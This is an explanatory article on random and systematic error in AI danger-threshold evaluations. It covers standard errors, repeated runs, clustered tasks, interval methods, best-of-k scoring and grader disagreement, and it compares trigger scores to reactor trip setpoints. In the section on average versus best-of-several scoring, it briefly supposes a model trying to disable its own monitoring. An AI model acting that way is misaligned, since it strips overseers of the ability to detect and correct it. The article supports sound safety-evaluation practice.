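# Random error in AI capability tests and the safety margin it requires at danger thresholds

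## What is random error in an AI test score, and why might a threshold need a margin for it?

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. The model attempts a set of tasks, such as writing a program that runs or answering a question about virology, and a grader (a program, a person or another AI model) decides whether each answer succeeded. Some AI safety policies use evaluations to check whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger precautions or a pause in development. The policies usually describe this threshold in words, for example as the ability to give serious help to a novice who wants to build a weapon, so someone has to decide which score on which test counts as reaching it.

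Suppose a test has 100 tasks that a model either passes or fails, and experts have set the danger level at a score of 50%. The developer has promised to act whenever a model scores 50% or higher. A model whose ability is exactly at the danger level would pass half of such tasks in the long run, but in one test it might pass 46 of the 100, or 53. The chance that it passes 49 or fewer is 46%, so a trigger at 50% misses this model almost half the time, even though the tasks are sound, the grading is correct and the model is using its full ability.

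The 50% is fictional, but criteria of this form exist. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares a model's results with fixed percentages for chemical, biological and other weapons of mass destruction. One criterion for chemical weapons is a 55% likelihood of weapon deployment, and the paper reports that the model falls below it.

A longer test does not help catch a model whose true ability is exactly at the trigger. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026), which concerns how factories approve production processes, derives the general result: when the true value equals the threshold, the chance of acceptance tends to one half as the sample grows. With 10,000 tasks instead of 100, the model in the example would still score below 50% about 49.6% of the time. A longer test does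 help with models some way above the trigger. A model whose true ability is 55% scores below the trigger about 13% of the time on 100 tasks, but less than one time in a thousand on 1,000 tasks. To catch a model exactly at the danger level much more than half the time, the developer has to lower the trigger.

### The true score and the error around it

The argument so far has assumed that a model has a real ability apart from any score it gets. We call this ability the true score, which is the average the model would get over endless tasks of the same kind, endless runs and perfect grading. Nobody ever observes it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, defines it precisely by treating the questions in a test as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of questions. The score on question *i* is then *s*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ, where *x*ᵢ is the average the model would get on that question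 over many attempts and *ε*ᵢ is the random difference from that average on one attempt. The true score is the average of *x* over the whole super-population.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates two quantities that a single percentage tends to blur. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, calls them "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also have to allow for which questions ended up in the test. Generalized accuracy seems clearly the right measure for a danger threshold, because a person who misuses a model will bring their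 own problems, not just the 100 that the testers wrote.

Experts write the tasks rather than drawing them at random from a list of everything a weapon-builder might ask. Miller calls the super-population hypothetical, and the objection that it is a fiction has some force. The calculation gives the error a test would have if its tasks resembled a random draw. It does not show whether the experts wrote tasks that are too easy or too hard.

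Granting the assumption, the typical size of the random error has a short formula. Statisticians call this size the standard error, and for independent pass-or-fail tasks, each attempted once, it is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the true score and *n* the number of tasks. In the running example that is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The term *p*(1 − *p*) measures how unpredictable a single task is, and it peaks at 50%. The *n* sits under a square root, so halving the error takes four times as many tasks. Miller's illustrations, with imaginary models but the real sizes of the tests, give a feel for the range: about 0.7 points on a mathematics test of 5,000 questions, and about 3 points on a programming test of 164.

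Evaluators don't know *p*, so they use the measured score in its place. They can then report a confidence interval, usually at the 95% level, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true score. A model that scores 44% on the 100-task test gets an interval from about 34% to 54%. Its score is below the 50% trigger, but the interval includes 50%, so the data are still compatible with a model at the danger level or somewhat past it.

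The formula fails at the extremes. If a model passes none of the tasks, the measured *p* is zero and so is the calculated standard error, which would imply perfect certainty. This matters for tests of rare harmful outputs, where zero is the hoped-for score. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that produces a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand has a 73.1% chance of producing none at all on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, more than any of the eight test sets in the comparison contains. A score of zero does still limit how high the harm rate is likely to be. Under the rule of three, a rule of thumb, zero events in *n* trials gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/*n*, so zero harms in 520 prompts is consistent with a rate of up to 0.57%, about one in 174.

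### Where a reactor's shutdown setpoint sits

Nuclear engineers have faced a version of this problem for decades. A power reactor has instruments that shut it down automatically, or "trip" it, when a measured quantity such as power climbs too high. The plant's safety analysis assumes that this protective action starts when the quantity reaches a particular value, the analytical limit. With perfect instruments, engineers could set the trip exactly there. Real instruments drift and read a little high or low, so the reactor could pass the limit while the instrument still showed a lower value. Engineers therefore put the setpoint, the reading at which the trip fires, below the analytical limit. The gap is an allowance for instrument error. A comment in the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1363* (2021) (the NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator)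 gives the industry standard's rule as a subtraction:

setpoint = analytical limit − total loop uncertainty,

where the last term is the combined error of the whole chain of instruments.

The Fort Calhoun nuclear plant in Nebraska is an example of this rule. Its analytical limit for reactor power was 112% of the rated level from the start of operation in 1973. The original safety report put the uncertainty of the high-power trip at 5.5 points, which gave a setpoint of 106.5%. By 2002 the calculated uncertainty was only 2.32 points, and the operator, Omaha Public Power District, asked to raise the setpoint from 107% to 109% (*Revision of the High Power Trip Setpoint*, 2002). The new setpoint was 3 points below the limit, which covered the 2.32 points of instrument error and left 0.68 to spare. The plant's later specification pages, *Safety Limits and Limiting Safety System Settings*, list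 the 109% setpoint and note that calibration and measurement errors could bring the actual power at a trip up to 112%.

Some setpoints in nuclear plants used to equal the limit in the plant's technical specifications, "leaving no apparent margin", according to the preface to the International Society of Automation's industry standard, *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018). The preface gives too small a margin as the most common reason setpoints drifted out of compliance. A trigger score equal to the danger level would also leave no margin.

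The right size for the allowance depends on how sure the engineers want to be. The NRC's current guidance, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (Regulatory Guide 1.105, Revision 4, 2021), endorses the ISA standard, though plants may use other methods if they can justify them. The guide quotes the standard's test, which requires engineers to estimate, for each independent source of random error, an interval that bounds the error "with a 95-percent probability, at a 95-percent confidence level". This is known as the 95/95 criterion, and the two 95s mean different things.

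The first 95 means that at least 95% of all the errors an instrument could make should fall inside the interval. The second accounts for the limited number of readings engineers have, since a short run may by luck look steadier than the instrument really is. They therefore widen the interval until the method would cover 95% of the errors at least 95% of the time. The plainest account is in the NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), a draft the agency never finalised, which refers engineers to standard tables of multipliers. For errors that follow a bell curve, the interval extends about 3.4 standard deviations either side of the average when the engineers have 10 readings, about 2.2 when they have 100, and 1.96 when they have so many that the second 95 no longer widens it. If they have too little data even for that, the standard tells them to choose a bounding value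 and document their reasons for it.

### From the reactor to the test

The parts of the scheme carry over to an AI evaluation fairly directly.

| Reactor | AI evaluation | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical limit | Danger level | A true score of 50% |
| Setpoint | Trigger score | 50% as first proposed |
| Instrument error | Random error in the score | Standard error of 5 points |
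| Allowance between limit and setpoint | Margin | Zero as first proposed |
| Trip that comes too late | Missed crossing | 46% chance for a model exactly at 50% |
| Spurious trip | False trip | 18% chance for a model at 45% |

The 2014 draft distinguishes the setpoint, a fixed number that engineers choose, from the "trippoint", the actual value at which the reactor shuts down. The trippoint equals the measured setpoint plus an unknown error, so it varies by chance. The same is true of a trigger score in an AI test. A developer can fix the trigger at 50% in a policy document, but the true score at which a model sets it off will vary. A model with a true score of 44% may set it off, while one with a true score of 56% may not.

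The second 95 matters less in the running example than in a reactor, because the developer can calculate from the formula, without calibration readings, that a pass-or-fail score at the danger level has a spread of 5 points. It matters more when the score contains error that the formula does not capture, such as disagreement between graders, because evaluators then have to estimate the spread from a limited number of repetitions.

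Random error differs by chance from one repetition to the next and shrinks when evaluators average enough independent repetitions, whereas systematic error pushes every repetition the same way. Suppose the testing software cuts long answers short, which lowers the model's score by eight points each time. A model with a true score of 50% would then average 42%, and a thousand repetitions would only make that wrong average very precise. Reactor engineers treat the two kinds of error differently. They combine independent random errors as the square root of the sum of their squares, because such errors partly cancel, so errors of 3 and 4 units make 5. They then add a known bias in full, so a bias of 2 units brings the total to 7. A margin that covers only random error offers little protection against systematic error, and the comparison with reactors is weakest on this point.

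### Missed crossings and false trips

A trigger can fail in two ways. A missed crossing happens when a model at or above the danger level has a measured score below the trigger score. A false trip happens when a model below the danger level has a measured score at or above the trigger score. On a given test, lowering the trigger makes missed crossings rarer and false trips more common. With the trigger at 50%, a model whose true score is 45% trips it 18% of the time. With the trigger at 45%, the same model trips it a little more than half the time.

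There is a good case for accepting more false alarms. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that tests of harmful capability should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because overlooking a model that helps a malicious user past a catastrophic threshold does more harm than a false alarm. It recommends studies large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. That seems right for the worst harms, but a developer that pauses over a harmless model loses time and money, and after a few false alarms its staff may start to look for reasons to dismiss them.

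Reactor operators know that a wider margin can cause more false alarms. Fort Calhoun wanted its setpoint raised because uneven water temperatures in a coolant pipe had made two of the protection channels show a power increase that had not happened, six times in the fuel cycle then under way. The manufacturer GE Hitachi objected to the 2014 draft on similar grounds. The draft treated errors in both directions alike, so 2.5% of errors would carry the reactor past the limit. The company's own method allowed 5%. GE Hitachi argued that the stricter figure would add almost nothing to safety and could cause many more spurious trips.

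In that draft, the NRC staff advised plants with too many spurious trips to consider more accurate equipment or more frequent calibration, and strongly advised against cutting the allowance below the full instrument error. The nearest equivalent in an AI evaluation is a longer test. With 400 tasks instead of 100, the standard error falls from 5 points to 2.5, so half the margin gives roughly the same protection against missing a threshold crossing.

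## How much would the score change with other tasks or another run?

A longer test has less random error, but tasks that measure dangerous skills take experts a long time to write and check. It usually takes less work to run the model on the same tasks again and average the scores. How much this helps depends on where the error comes from.

### Sampling error and run-to-run variance

A score of 46 out of 100 could have come out differently for two reasons. The testers might have written easier or harder tasks, and the error from having only this selection is called sampling error. The model might also have answered the same tasks differently, and this variation is called run-to-run variance. Miller (2024) separated the two for AI tests using the law of total variance, a standard result in statistics. Wang (2025) builds on that treatment in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and calls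 them data noise and prediction noise.

The derivation starts from the model of a score in the previous section, *s*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ, where *x*ᵢ is the model's long-run average on task *i* and *ε*ᵢ is the chance difference on one attempt. Write *σ*ᵢ² for the variance of *ε*ᵢ. If the model attempts the task *K* times and the evaluators average the results, the variance of the chance part falls to *σ*ᵢ²/*K*. The *x*ᵢ part stays the same, because another attempt does not make the task easier or harder. The chance part averages zero on every task, whatever its difficulty, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their variances add. Averaging over *n* independent tasks then divides the sum by *n*:

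variance of the score = (Var(*x*) + E[*σ*²]/*K*)/*n*.

Var(*x*) measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this model, and E[*σ*²] is the run-to-run variance of a task's score, averaged over tasks. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

Suppose the model's chance *x* of passing each of the 100 tasks in the running example is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The average of *x* is then 1/2 and the average of *x*² is 1/3, so Var(*x*) = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. A pass-or-fail task has *σ*² = *x*(1 − *x*), which averages 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. With one run, the variance of the score is (1/12 + 1/6)/100 = 0.0025, so the standard error is 5.0 points.

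The simpler formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) gave the same 5 points. The two results always match when a model attempts each pass-or-fail task once, because Var(*x*) and E[*σ*²] then add up to *p*(1 − *p*) however the difficulty varies. Evaluators who use the simpler formula have therefore already counted the run-to-run variance and should not add it again.

With four runs the standard error falls to 3.5 points. More runs can't bring it below 2.9, because they don't reduce the variance of 1/12 between tasks. A single run on 300 tasks would also give 2.9, so in this example tripling the number of tasks reduces the error as much as unlimited runs would.

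How much repeating the test reduces the error depends heavily on how difficulty varies across the tasks. The table gives the standard error, in points, for three models that all have a true score of 50% on a test of 100 tasks.

| Runs | Difficulty ranges evenly | Every task is a coin flip | Half the tasks certain, half hopeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
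| 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Endless | 2.9 | 0 | 5.0 |

In the last column, every run gives the same score, but another 100 tasks of the same kind could easily have given 45% or 55%. The identical scores make the test look more precise than it is. Wang criticises evaluators who report the spread between repeated runs as the only measure of error, because that spread leaves out sampling error.

They would be right if the evaluators cared only about the tasks in the test, because there would then be no error from sampling tasks. Wang's examples are a driving theory exam with published questions and a list of famous open problems. A danger test might qualify if experts had listed every step needed to build a particular weapon and the test covered all of them. The running example would then have a standard error of 4.1 points with one run and 2.0 with four, and enough runs would bring it close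 to zero. Most danger tests only sample what a malicious user might ask, so they need the full formula.

Pooling repeated attempts at the same tasks makes the standard error too small. Four runs of 100 tasks produce 400 results, and an evaluator who treats them as 400 independent tasks gets a standard error of 2.5 points instead of the correct 3.5. Miller recommends averaging the attempts on each task and then calculating the standard error from the 100 averages.

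### How much scores vary between runs

The largest experiment covered here tested AI agents, which are models connected to software (a scaffold) that lets them run commands and edit files. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. Automated tests decide whether the agent has fixed each problem. The study paired each of three models with two versions of the scaffold, making six agents. Each agent attempted all 500 tasks ten times at its model's usual settings and ten more times at settings that should in theory remove all randomness, for 60,000 attempts in total.

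Across the 12 combinations of agent and settings, the highest and lowest of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. On a test with 100 tasks of the same kind, the median standard deviation would be about 3.4 points.

Ten runs on the same tasks don't measure sampling error directly, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. The model DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% with one of the scaffolds, and the simple formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points for one run at that score. The standard deviation between its runs was 1.5 points. Squaring both figures to get variances, we find that run-to-run variance was about half of the total and sampling error made up the rest. For Devstral-2, a larger model that averaged 63.5% with the other scaffold, the standard deviation between runs was 1.1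 points, and run-to-run variance was only about a quarter of the total.

These shares are imprecise, but both are lower than the two-thirds that an even range of difficulty implies. If run-to-run variance were a quarter of the total in the running example, unlimited repeat runs would lower the standard error from 5.0 points to 4.3. A developer who assumed two-thirds would expect 2.9 points and set too small a margin. It is safer to estimate the split from repeated runs of the test itself.

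Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that run-to-run variance was usually larger than the variance from the choice of questions. The two findings don't conflict, because Wang measured the error in the difference between two models that answered the same questions. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so much of the sampling error cancels when evaluators subtract one score from the other. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models near 50% have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level if evaluators use one run each and ignore that the models answered the same questions. If evaluators account for the shared questions and use many runs, 2 to 4 points is enough.

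This doesn't help with a fixed trigger score, because only one model is involved. A developer could benefit from it by asking a different question, such as whether a new model does better than an older one that experts have already judged safe by other means.

Some tasks in a test contribute more than others to the variance between runs. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) ran one mid-range model five times on 32 test cases for coding assistants. The model's overall score, an average of six measures on a 100-point scale, varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 points. Most of that variation came from the one measure made up of pass-or-fail checks. On those checks, 15 cases passed in all five runs, one failed in all five, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. The paper describes these unstable cases as a small set, but they are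 half of the test.

The AgentLens counts are detailed enough to apply the formula. If the 32 cases are independent, run-to-run variance made up a little under two-thirds of the total variance in the pass rate, close to the share in the evenly ranging example. The pass rate in a single run would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, far more than the 0.94 for the overall score. A danger test that relies on pass-or-fail results would have to allow for the larger figure.

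Extra runs are better used on the unstable tasks, since a task the model always passes adds no run-to-run variance. But five passes in a row are weak evidence that the model always passes a task, because a model with an 80% chance of passing would pass five times in a row about a third of the time.

Scores can also change when the agent's work stays the same. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents eight hours to speed up each of 32 scientific programs and scored them on the share of running time they saved. The standard deviation across three runs was 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 points for Hy4-Preview. The researchers then scored the finished programs twice more without changing them. The overall score still changed by about 1.5 points, partly because running times vary a little and partly because ten of the 173 programs passed the correctness checks in only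 one of the two scorings. For seven of those ten, the difference was whether the program's numerical error fell within the permitted limit.

For GPT-6 Astra, this rescoring error accounted for about a third of the variance between runs, although three runs are far too few to be sure of the fraction. On an earlier version of the benchmark, eight agents had three runs each. An agent's score on a single task varied by 7 to 13 points on average. Its score on the whole test varied by only 0.6 to 3.9 points because high results on some tasks offset low results on others, but with only 32 tasks, much of the variation remains.

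### Why the same model gives different answers

Most run-to-run variance starts with the deliberate randomness in how language models generate text. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same task should in principle produce the same answer every time.

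Miller advises against using temperature 0 to remove run-to-run variance. For example, a model might answer true-or-false questions in one token, with its chance of being right spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature 0, it always gets a question right if that chance was above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise. The results then follow the pattern in the last column of the table, where repeating questions doesn't help. The variance between tasks triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and all of it is sampling error.

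Setting the temperature to 0 can also shift the average score. If the model's chances of answering correctly range evenly from 1/3 to 1 across questions, its usual score is 67%, but its score at temperature 0 is 75%. For multiple-choice questions that need no written reasoning, Miller recommends using the probability the model gives to the right answer as its score. This removes run-to-run variance as well as endless repetition would, without changing the model's behaviour.

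Bjarnason and colleagues found that temperature 0 did not make their agents repeatable. One agent's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% over ten runs at that setting, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Another's standard deviation rose from 0.7 points at its usual temperature to 1.2 at temperature 0. More seriously for a danger test, the setting lowered DeepSWE-preview's average with one scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%. An evaluator who chose temperature 0 to get a less noisy measurement would have understated that agent's ability by 11 points, and repeating the test at that setting would not have revealed the error.

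The randomness that remains at temperature 0 comes from rounding, according to earlier studies that Bjarnason and colleagues cite. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server is handling together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, these tiny differences can change which one has the higher probability.

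One changed token then affects everything after it, because the model reads its own earlier text before choosing each new token. In runs of DeepSWE-preview with one scaffold, two attempts at the same task first differed at a median of the fifth token at the usual temperature and the 56th at temperature 0. Both are very early, since an agent may write and read many thousands of tokens before it finishes.

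In one case, Bjarnason and colleagues traced two attempts by a model running at temperature 0 to add a feature to Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The attempts were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one agent planned to search for a particular piece of code, while the other planned to check the source code. The first agent looked inside a single file and later put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole folder, studied the code more carefully and solved the task.

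According to the paper, this effect should make scores on longer tasks more variable. That seems likely for run-to-run variance, but on pass-or-fail tests the total variance for one run on independent tasks is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, whether the tasks take a minute or a day. If chance decides more of the results on long tasks, run-to-run variance makes up more of that total and sampling error less, which would make repeated runs more useful. However, long tasks cost more to repeat, and tests made of them tend to have fewer tasks.

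### The effect of the test machines

A slow or overloaded computer can also make an agent fail. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* measured this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the largest and smallest allowances of computing resources. The standard error of a single run on 89 tasks is at most 5.3 points, so the choice of machine can affect the score as much as all the random error in the formula.

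If the load on shared machines rises and falls, it affects each run differently, which adds random error that averaging over runs can reduce. A fixed limit on time or memory shifts every run's score in the same direction, usually downwards, so averaging doesn't remove the effect. Scores that are too low are a particular problem in a danger test, because the people the test is meant to guard against may have better machines and more patience than the evaluators.

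The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used the same method to set the limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more resources than the agents needed, then chose limits that did not affect the results. Every task now has eight hours, and the leading models rarely or never run out of time. The maintainers report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0, and therefore less noise. But limits that are generous for one model can still restrict another. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes hit the time limit, and it used 21.6 billion tokens on the test, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

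Faulty tasks also distort scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Correcting them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the order of the 19 agents. The defects are therefore tolerable for ranking models, but not when a developer compares one score with a fixed danger level.

Safety systems can interrupt a test as well. In Accelerate Bench, the provider's safety classifiers stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on three of the 32 tasks after flagging the work as related to cybersecurity or biology. The model scored 65.6% on the other 29 tasks, or 59.4% overall if the three stopped tasks count as failures. Danger tests focus on the subjects that such classifiers flag, so evaluators need to decide in advance whether they are testing the model alone or with its safeguards.

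### Tasks that come in families

Tasks are often not independent draws, although everything so far has assumed they are. Test writers often base several questions on the same material, such as a laboratory procedure or a vulnerable program. A model will tend to pass or fail all of these questions together, depending on whether it understands the material, so five of them carry less information than five unrelated questions.

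Miller handles this with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. The calculation starts with the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of tasks in the same family. The term is positive when both results are above the average or both below it, and negative when they fall on opposite sides. If all families have *m* tasks and the scores of two tasks in a family have correlation *ρ*, the result simplifies to

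clustered variance = ordinary variance × (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

If the 100 tasks in the running example form 20 families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same family, the variance of the score triples and the standard error rises from 5.0 points to 8.7. If tasks in a family always passed or failed together, the test would have only 20 independent results and the standard error would be 11.2 points.

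Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models on three public tests. It was largest on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The 9,622 questions therefore give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage.

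A developer who overlooks the families could set a margin a third of the size it should be. More runs won't fix this, because every run uses the same families. The 32 test cases in AgentLens are also grouped this way, as 16 scenarios that each appear once with a neutral simulated user and once with a rude one. My estimate of its error treats the 32 cases as independent, so it is probably too low.

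### Intervals for small tests

The usual 95% confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve more closely as the number of results grows. Specialised tests often have few results because good tasks are expensive to make. CUAD, a test of contract reading with 510 documents, cost an estimated $2 million. Some other well-known tests have only 75 or 15 tasks.

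In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova simulated such tests to check the usual interval. They drew true scores uniformly between 0% and 100%, generated thousands of tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 tasks, and counted how often the interval contained the true score. At 100 tasks, the nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, so it missed 1.5 times as often as it should. It did worse on smaller tests. Bootstrapping, a popular alternative that resamples the observed results thousands of times, also missed too often.

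The trouble is worst near the ends of the scale. For a model that passes 2 tasks out of 20, the common methods give these 95% intervals:

| Method | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (bell curve) | −3% | 23% |
| Wilson | 3% | 30% |
| Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) | 1% | 32% |
| Bayesian, with an even prior | 3% | 30% |

The usual interval includes negative scores, which are impossible. Its upper limit of 23% is a more serious problem for safety. If the danger level on this test were 25%, the usual method would appear to rule out a dangerous model, but the other three would not.

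The exact binomial interval includes every true score that would make a result as extreme as 2 out of 20 reasonably likely. It uses directly calculated probabilities instead of a bell curve. The 46% chance of a missed crossing in the running example comes from the same kind of calculation. By construction, the exact interval contains the true score at least 95% of the time, but it tends to be wider than necessary. Wilson's interval is an approximation that contains the true score closer to 95% of the time on average.

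The Bayesian method first treats every true score from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, then updates on the results. After *S* passes in *N* tasks, the updated beliefs follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *S* and 1 + *N* − *S*, and the interval covers the middle 95% of it. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this or Wilson's interval. The exact interval has some merit for a danger test, since its extra width errs on the side of caution.

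All three alternatives assume independent tasks with one attempt each. Bowyer and colleagues found that even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow for small tests with families of related tasks. Only a Bayesian model with a separate pass rate for each family had the right coverage at every test size they tried. The same model suits repeated runs if evaluators treat each task as a family and its attempts as the members.

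A Bayesian interval depends on the starting assumption, or prior, which matters most when data are scarce. Bowyer and colleagues tested this by keeping the even prior while simulating models that were mostly good or mostly bad. The Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones and often did better. These findings are largely consistent with Miller, who recommends the usual method for tests with many questions. For scores near the middle of the scale, the choice of method matters little even with 100 tasks. At a score of 44%, the usual interval runs from 34% to 54% and Wilson's from 35% to 54%.

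### Average run or best of several?

Repeated runs give evaluators several results to combine for each task. The formulas above average them. Evaluators can also count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, which researchers call pass@*k* for *k* attempts. A stricter measure, pass^*k*, counts a task as solved only if all *k* attempts succeed. The table compares the three measures for the running example, with difficulty ranging evenly, and for two agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested.

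| | Average attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 50.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

If the danger level were 50%, DeepSWE-preview would be 16 points below it on the average and 3 points above it on the best of five. Among the 12 combinations, the largest gain from one attempt to five was 24.9 points. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gain of about 8 points from a single attempt to the best of three, across four models on 106 office tasks in business software. These gaps are larger than most of the random errors in this section, so a trigger score means little unless the policy also states the number of attempts.

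Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises choosing the measure whose failures most resemble those in actual use. For misuse, that choice depends on whether an attacker can try again and recognise a success. Someone using a model to break into a computer can easily do both, because the attack either works or it doesn't, and a failure may waste only a few minutes. The best of several attempts is clearly the better measure there, and five attempts may be too few. A novice following a model's instructions in a laboratory could lose weeks and scarce materials with each failure, and may not be able to tell which of five answers is right. The average across attempts better reflects the novice's chances, although an expert could pick out the good answer.

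For some dangers, the chance of succeeding on a single attempt matters most. A model that tried to disable its own monitoring, for example, might be caught the first time it failed. Five successes in five attempts is a suitable measure for products that have to be reliable, but an attacker doesn't need to succeed every time. I can't think of a danger test for which it would be the right measure on its own.

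Best-of-several scoring overstates ability on questions that a model can guess. With four options and five independent guesses, random guessing would produce at least one right answer 76% of the time. The measure makes sense only when a success is unlikely to happen by luck and the attacker could recognise it.

Evaluators should also avoid using the highest total from several complete runs. DeepSWE-preview's best run of ten scored 37.0%, while the average was 34.4%. The 2.6-point difference is mostly luck and would tend to grow with more runs. The best run's score is also well below the 52.9% that an attacker could reach by retrying each task separately.

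To estimate the best of five well, evaluators should make more than five attempts. If a model solves a task in *c* of *m* attempts, the standard estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain at least one success:

1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. A task that the model solves in 2 of 10 attempts gets 1 − 56/252, or 78%, for the best of five. Averaging over every group in this way is less noisy than making five attempts and recording whether any of them worked. Even the crude version has a standard error of only 3.7 points in the running example, compared with 3.4 for the average of five runs. The developer does have to set the danger level on the same basis, since a level that experts chose with single attempts in mind would be too low for the best of five.

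## How much do graders disagree, and does the error average out?

The standard errors calculated so far are right only if graders mark every answer correctly, but graders pass some bad answers and fail some good ones. Some of these mistakes cancel out over a long test, while others shift the score by the same amount however many tasks there are.

### Programs, experts and AI models as graders

A program is the most consistent grader. It runs each answer through a set of checks and always gives the same answer the same verdict, except in borderline cases of timing or rounding. Its mistakes come from the checks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the 731 programming tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some checks require details that the task never mentioned, so they fail correct answers. Others cover too little of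 the requested feature and pass incomplete work. Running the test again repeats these mistakes.

Automated tests can be much more lenient graders than people. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research group that tests AI agents, had four maintainers of open-source software review 296 AI-written changes to their projects. After METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, the automated tests passed about 24 percentage points more of the AI's work than the maintainers did. The tests wrongly rejected valid work on only one of the 27 problems that METR checked for that mistake. The 24-point gap probably overstates the leniency that would matter in a danger test, because maintainers also reject working code for poor style, which an attacker wouldn't care about.

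Evaluators often have human experts grade biology and chemistry answers, because experts can recognise a good answer that the test's writers did not foresee. Experts are slow and expensive, though, and some grade more strictly than others.

An AI model can grade thousands of free-text answers cheaply, usually with a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". People may approve of an AI model's grading without agreeing closely with its scores. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human graders rated the automated grading acceptable or mainly acceptable 96% of the time, but the correlation between its scores and theirs was only 0.54.

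### How much experts disagree

The most relevant measurement for danger tests comes from *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing whether a model would help someone cause chemical or biological harm. Three specialists independently scored 50 answers from 0 to 100 for how useful they would be to such a person, and their averages were 46, 44 and 36. They also scored 50 conversations for how well the model resisted pressure to help, and their averages were 63, 62 and 51. The same specialist gave the lowest average both times.

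Jin and colleagues describe this as close agreement, and by the usual statistics it is. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers, was 0.85 for the harmful answers and 0.91 for the conversations. When the experts sorted items into safe, borderline and unsafe, their agreement, measured by kappa, was about 0.7, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

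Those figures are less reassuring for a fixed threshold than for ranking answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, includes sample text in which a panel of experts treats scores of 45–65% as moderately concerning. If a developer applied that band to the harm scores in FUSE, one expert's average would fall inside it and the other two experts' averages would fall below it.

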